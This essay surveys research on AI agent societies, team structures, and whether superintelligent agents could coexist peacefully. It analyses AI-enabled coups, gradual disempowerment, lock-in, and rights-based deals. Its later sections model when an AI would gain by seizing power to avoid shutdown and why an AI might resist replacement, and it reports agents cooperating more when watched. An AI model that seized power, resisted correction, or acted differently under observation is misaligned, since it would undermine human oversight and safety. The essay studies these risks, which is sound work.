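*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of posts and comments by 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It reported that the agents had spontaneously developed governance, economies and religion. The evidence for governance was 99,952 mentions found by keyword search. These mentions don't show that institutions exist, because even a post complaining that Moltbook had no government could be counted. An institution would need rules that changed what members did.

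Other findings by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents had little society to govern. When one agent replied to another, the other replied in turn in only 4.1 percent of pairs. Almost half of the topic communities went inactive within an hour of being created. About one agent in seven showed signs of belonging to a coordinated group, such as puppet accounts with a single owner. Activity also peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were directing many of the agents.

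Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no true society of AI agents exists yet. They think such a society would need a large population of autonomous agents that pursue their own objectives, live under shared rules and keep affecting one another over time. They consider Moltbook large enough, but point out that we can't tell from its public posts how much the agents decide for themselves.

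### Do AI teams work better with a manager?

Experiments on working teams are better controlled. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops. Each team wrote one report with a manager that could reject work and order up to two revisions, and another with a manager that could only comment. The reports written with a comment-only manager were clearer and scored slightly higher for usefulness, 4.72 out of 5 compared with 4.62. Teams processed about 50% more text when the manager could reject work.

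The first drafts were equally good, so the revisions seem to have caused the difference. After revision, the reports contained 53 percent more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager's authority helps when the manager can check the work, but their experiment could not confirm this, because both kinds of team were about equally accurate on easily checked facts. The gap in quality was small, other language models scored the reports, and earlier comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams have had conflicting results.

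*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested more ways of organizing a team. In a pilot study, teams with a coordinator that assigned everyone's role scored 0.64 out of 1 for quality. Teams whose members all chose their roles at the same time scored 0.50, because members duplicated one another's work. The best teams scored 0.72. Their members worked in a fixed order, and each saw what the earlier ones had finished before choosing its role.

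In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5 percent better when agents chose their own roles than when they had fixed ones, while GLM-5 did 9.6 percent worse. Dochkina concludes that agents below a certain level of capability need more structure. This supports the idea that more intelligent agents would need a boss less. However, the effect was small for Claude, and the best teams still relied on an order the designer had set.

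Teams without a coordinator also have technical problems. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) expected that these teams would send more messages and interfere with one another's files, while a centralized team could be delayed by one slow member. When they let small teams of coding agents divide the work themselves, they found the kinds of conflict and delay that engineers know from computer networks.

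The agents in each of these teams shared a goal, so the experiments show whether a manager helps agents organize their work, but not whether agents with opposing aims could keep the peace without a ruler.

### Ability and aims

Changing a model's instructions provides the clearest evidence that cooperation depends on more than ability. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked models to write game strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another about 1 percent of the time, while its cooperative strategies always did. The same model wrote both, so the difference came from the instructions. The effect varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated with one another 41 percent of the time.

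An agent's cooperation can also depend on whether others can see its actions. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT Sol 5.6 gave more weight to another agent's rewards, and gave up more of the tasks it preferred, when its actions were public. A community of such agents might need constant monitoring to keep cooperating.

These results count against the claim that intelligence alone brings cooperation. More capable models are generally better at working together when they try, but capability doesn't ensure that they will try. The results fit better with the weaker claim that capable agents can cooperate if they have suitable aims, incentives and enforceable contracts.

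Greater intelligence could correct some of the mistakes in these experiments, but that would not always increase cooperation. A smarter o3 might have shared information, since it had nothing to gain by withholding it, but a smarter player in the strong position on Wyse's boards might have used that position to demand most of the points.

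## Would power be concentrated before such a community could form?

A community of equals might never form, even if it would be stable once it did. The commitment folk theorem allows an equal division only if no member could guarantee itself more without a deal. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units. If each could hold 30 by force, an even split is one possible equilibrium. If one could hold 95, it would never accept 50, however well the other bargained. Superintelligent agents would start with whatever computers, money and weapons their makers had given them or let them take, so it matters who holds power while people are still building them.

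### Soldiers who never refuse

Anyone who tries to seize a country needs other people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who had detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

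Suppose a plot needs 100 officers and fails if even one refuses, and each has a 95 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one AI system replace them, the copies will probably all decide the same way, so the chance that all 100 obey is close to 95 percent.

The plotter might not be a head of state. Davidson and colleagues also describe insiders at an AI company who secretly make its systems loyal to themselves before an army adopts those systems. Or a small group could keep the most capable system to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons that nobody else could match.

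Identical copies could also make a coup harder. If developers trained every military system to refuse illegal orders, a plotter would find no willing copy. Davidson and colleagues recommend this training, along with audits for hidden loyalties. But somebody has to decide which orders are illegal, and anyone who can retrain the systems can change which orders they refuse. As developers get better at making AI obedient, whoever gives the orders gains more complete control.

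### Governments that don't need their people

Most people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, people will lose those wages, and with them much of their influence as customers.

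Suppose a government takes 30 percent of what people earn, and spending 10 on schools would raise their earnings by 50. The government would collect an extra 15, so even a ruler who cared only about revenue would build the schools. If AI does most of the work and schooling raises earnings by only 5, the government would collect only an extra 1.5, and the same ruler would close them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to care what their citizens want. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and army, while a government with enough AI systems might not need its citizens for either.

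Competition makes it hard to stop AI systems from taking over decisions from people. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one whose AI decides faster and better. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on influencing the laws that might restrain them. For a while, people might live well on investments or government payments as the economy grew, while AI systems made more and more decisions. Later, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford what they needed to live.

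In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in this story never fight back. Every feedback loop in it makes the problem worse, whereas real societies also resist changes they dislike. They can even react in advance, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Fear of becoming powerless could likewise lead to strikes, new laws or violent unrest long before AI had made anyone powerless.

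This is a good reason not to assume the decline is automatic. But strikes and mutinies work only while employers and governments still need the people taking part, so resistance would have to come early. It might also fail, or give a government an excuse to take emergency powers.

### How much is a head start worth?

Power could also become concentrated in a single developer. Suppose two developers make the same progress, but one is always three months behind. The leader's advantage then depends on how quickly AI is improving.

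| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

If AI progress speeds up enough, a follower that is never more than three months behind the leader could still be left helpless. This might happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

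Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. When they first tested leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. That is a reason to doubt the bottom rows of the table for now. But much of the work of making AI faster and cheaper is easy to check, so a lead could still grow.

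Followers can catch up by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its software. A leader that expects this has a reason to keep its methods secret and use its advantage while it lasts. Its rivals, like the declining side in the two-pies example, then have a reason to attack first.

### Could one arrangement last forever?

Tyrannies have usually ended, partly because tyrants die and their officials don't all share their goals. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do everything humans can do would remove both weaknesses. It could then make an arrangement of power or values practically irreversible, which they call lock-in.

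A lasting institution could store exact copies of AI minds that shared its original goals in many places. If it suspected that experience had changed one of its systems, it could ask a fresh copy to decide instead. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority. If each of 11 copies had a 1 percent chance of drifting from the original goals, and they drifted independently, a majority would drift only about once in two billion votes. Voting wouldn't help if the same argument persuaded all the copies, so a very cautious institution might forbid thinking that could lead to such arguments, including philosophy.

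The institution would also have to survive its enemies. If it started with unchallenged military and economic power, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building rival weapons or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for at least millions of years, unless it met a more powerful alien civilization.

They argue that this is feasible, not that anyone would do it, and they assume that engineers will learn to give AI systems the intended goals. If engineers keep building more capable systems without learning this, the more likely result is permanent rule by AI systems whose goals nobody chose. The same methods could also protect a good arrangement, such as an institution that ensures future decisions are democratic, which is one of their examples. A community of equals could use them to stop any member from taking over, but it would have to exist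 before somebody locked in a different arrangement.

Someone with overwhelming power could also choose to give it up. King Juan Carlos of Spain inherited the dictator Francisco Franco's powers in 1975 and three years later supported a constitution that left him with a mainly ceremonial role. But he faced strikes, an organized opposition and neighbours who wouldn't admit a dictatorship to the European Community. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would be under much less pressure to give up power.

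### Where would humans stand?

Even if superintelligent agents formed a peaceful community with no ruler, humans could still lose everything. In the winter of 1884–85, fourteen states met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and nobody represented the Africans. One rule required a state taking a new stretch of coast to notify the others so that they could object. The agreement was a success for the powers that signed it, in that the European powers mostly avoided fighting one another over the continent. By 1914 they controlled nearly all of it except Ethiopia and Liberia.

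Ethiopia stayed independent partly because the European powers were rivals. It bought rifles from France, Russia and even Italy, then defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. If humans' safety came to depend on rivalry between AI systems, better cooperation between them could be very bad for humans.

Under the bargaining theory of war, the weak can expect little from a peaceful settlement. If A is certain to win a war against B, and in the fighting would lose only a thousandth of what they are dividing, it will refuse any share below 0.999. B can therefore expect at most a thousandth. That would be plenty for humanity if they were dividing a galaxy, but a thousandth of Earth's land is about the size of Bangladesh.

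Models of strategic conflict may not apply when one side is so much stronger than the other. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* points out that they don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the people risk almost nothing.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect a deal with an AI that wants to preserve itself to last only until the AI can take over. They think AI is less like a predator, which would starve if it wiped out its prey, than like an invasive species, which can displace native species that live the way it does, because developers design AI to do what people do now. They recommend building AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. A world that followed this advice strictly would have no community of superintelligent agents.

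The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about living beside far more capable machines. He compares it to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need a country that respects their property. If the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human savings, people could live comfortably on what they owned. The machines would have some reason to keep that law, because taking people's savings would alarm everyone else who owned anything.

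Wei Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and so would have no reason to keep the laws that protected humans. An AI that people can shut down or alter could even be at a disadvantage, because it would have trouble merging with one that they can't. Dai's reply is strong only if merging takes few resources.

Even if AI systems kept using law, it might not protect humans. Colonial powers used law to take land from the people they ruled. In 1885 King Leopold II's Congo state claimed all "vacant" land, which in practice came to include forests where villagers hunted and gathered. Hanson's hope therefore depends on AI systems being unable or unwilling to write laws that protect their own property but not ours.

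### Would rights for AI systems make humans safer?

Some writers think humans should offer AI systems a deal while humans still have something to bargain with. A model in Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, helps show what the deal would have to achieve. Suppose an AI earns 1 unit of reward per step and values a reward one step later at 99 percent of the same reward now. While humans control it, there is a 1 percent chance at each step that they shut it down for good.

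If the AI cooperates, its expected reward is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If it seizes power immediately, it misses one step's reward and takes a one-time penalty, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. Its expected reward is then 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, minus the penalty, so it gains by seizing power unless the penalty is more than about 49. Saklakov proves that if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, no stable peace is possible, because humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first.

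The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt lowered the AI's payoff by 10 and failure gained it nothing, the AI would attack only if its chance of success was above about 61 percent. Strong rivals could therefore keep the peace by making success less likely. In the model, humans could also remove the AI's motive to attack by promising never to shut it down. If the AI believed them, cooperation would be worth 100 to it, more than it could get by fighting.

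*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a social contract based on such a promise. An AI would own the computing power it needs and its weights, the learned numbers that define it, and deleting it would be a crime. In return, it would pay taxes and be legally liable for its actions. Sekatskaya expects AI systems to keep to the contract because they would police one another and because a war would endanger the power grids and chip factories they need, though she admits that no contract can guarantee peace.

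The promise works less well if a takeover would bring the AI more than safety. If a takeover also doubled the AI's reward per step, fighting would be worth 198 minus its cost, and a promise worth 100 would prevent it only if that cost was above 98. AI's need for people to run chip factories protects humans only until robots can run them. And AI systems that policed one another might protect only each other, as the powers at Berlin did.

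Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, agree that current law encourages conflict. A company owns its AI, and if the AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and threatening to punish it would do little to deter it because it already expects to be shut down. But they doubt that a right not to be shut down would solve this. Humans couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting that right as AI grew more capable, and the right would help the AI only by making humans worse off.

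One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue if it were broken. But an AI could trade a cure for cancer for computing power, and billions of deals like this could make peace worth more than war. Suppose trade earns an AI 10 a year, with a 95 percent chance of continuing from each year to the next. Its expected total is 10/0.05 = 200, so it would rather trade than seize assets worth 100. If humans became less useful and trade earned it only 4 a year, the total would fall to 80 and seizing the assets would be worth more.

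The argument therefore depends on humans remaining useful. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AI surpasses them at everything. Suppose an AI could spend an hour on a job worth $50 or on other work worth $1,000. It would gain by paying a human $40 to do the smaller job, however long the human took. This is a sound argument for trade, but it doesn't guarantee that $40 will buy enough food if AI systems are bidding for farmland. Property rights could also help AI systems sooner become richer than people. Salib and Goldstein say that the rights are "not a panacea", and see them as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI.

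We might be able to give AI systems rights and still turn them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances rights against one another and allows the state to override them after a fair procedure, so a court could approve the shutdown of a dangerous AI. The procedure would protect a harmless AI from arbitrary deletion. But an AI that expected to lose its case would still have the motive Saklakov describes for attacking.

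### Keeping power divided

Several companies in the United States and China are building advanced models, so power is still fairly divided among AI developers. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for one group to have dangerous abilities that nobody else could match. Since wide access also helps criminals, they want societies to become much better at withstanding attacks and accidents. But access to the same model doesn't make its users equal, because someone with a million chips can run far more copies than someone with a thousand.

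They also argue that how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than how quickly AI improves. For example, AI might discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Such delays would give courts, legislatures and rival developers time to respond to a growing concentration of power. But the organizations best placed to seize power, AI companies and armies, would probably face shorter delays than hospitals, because an AI company can use its own systems and an army can order its staff to adopt AI.

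Outside checks could restrain AI companies. As Sekatskaya notes, leaders of these companies have proposed slowing down when safety testing falls behind. In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. These measures would stop a company from being the only judge of its own systems. They would also give the government more control over the most capable AI, so courts and legislatures would need the power to check the government too.

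Forethought proposes a broader aim that it calls viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. It is an intermediate stage rather than a final design like a utopia. A society can avoid catastrophe, learn to settle disputes without war and keep many futures open before it knows its ideal form, just as a teenager can get a good education before knowing what career to choose. A viatopia wouldn't have to be a community of equals at first, but it would have to prevent anyone from making such a community impossible.

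Forethought adds that a viatopia must be hard to overturn. It would therefore have to lock in a few rules to keep all other options open, and whoever held the most power at the time would probably have the most say in choosing those rules.
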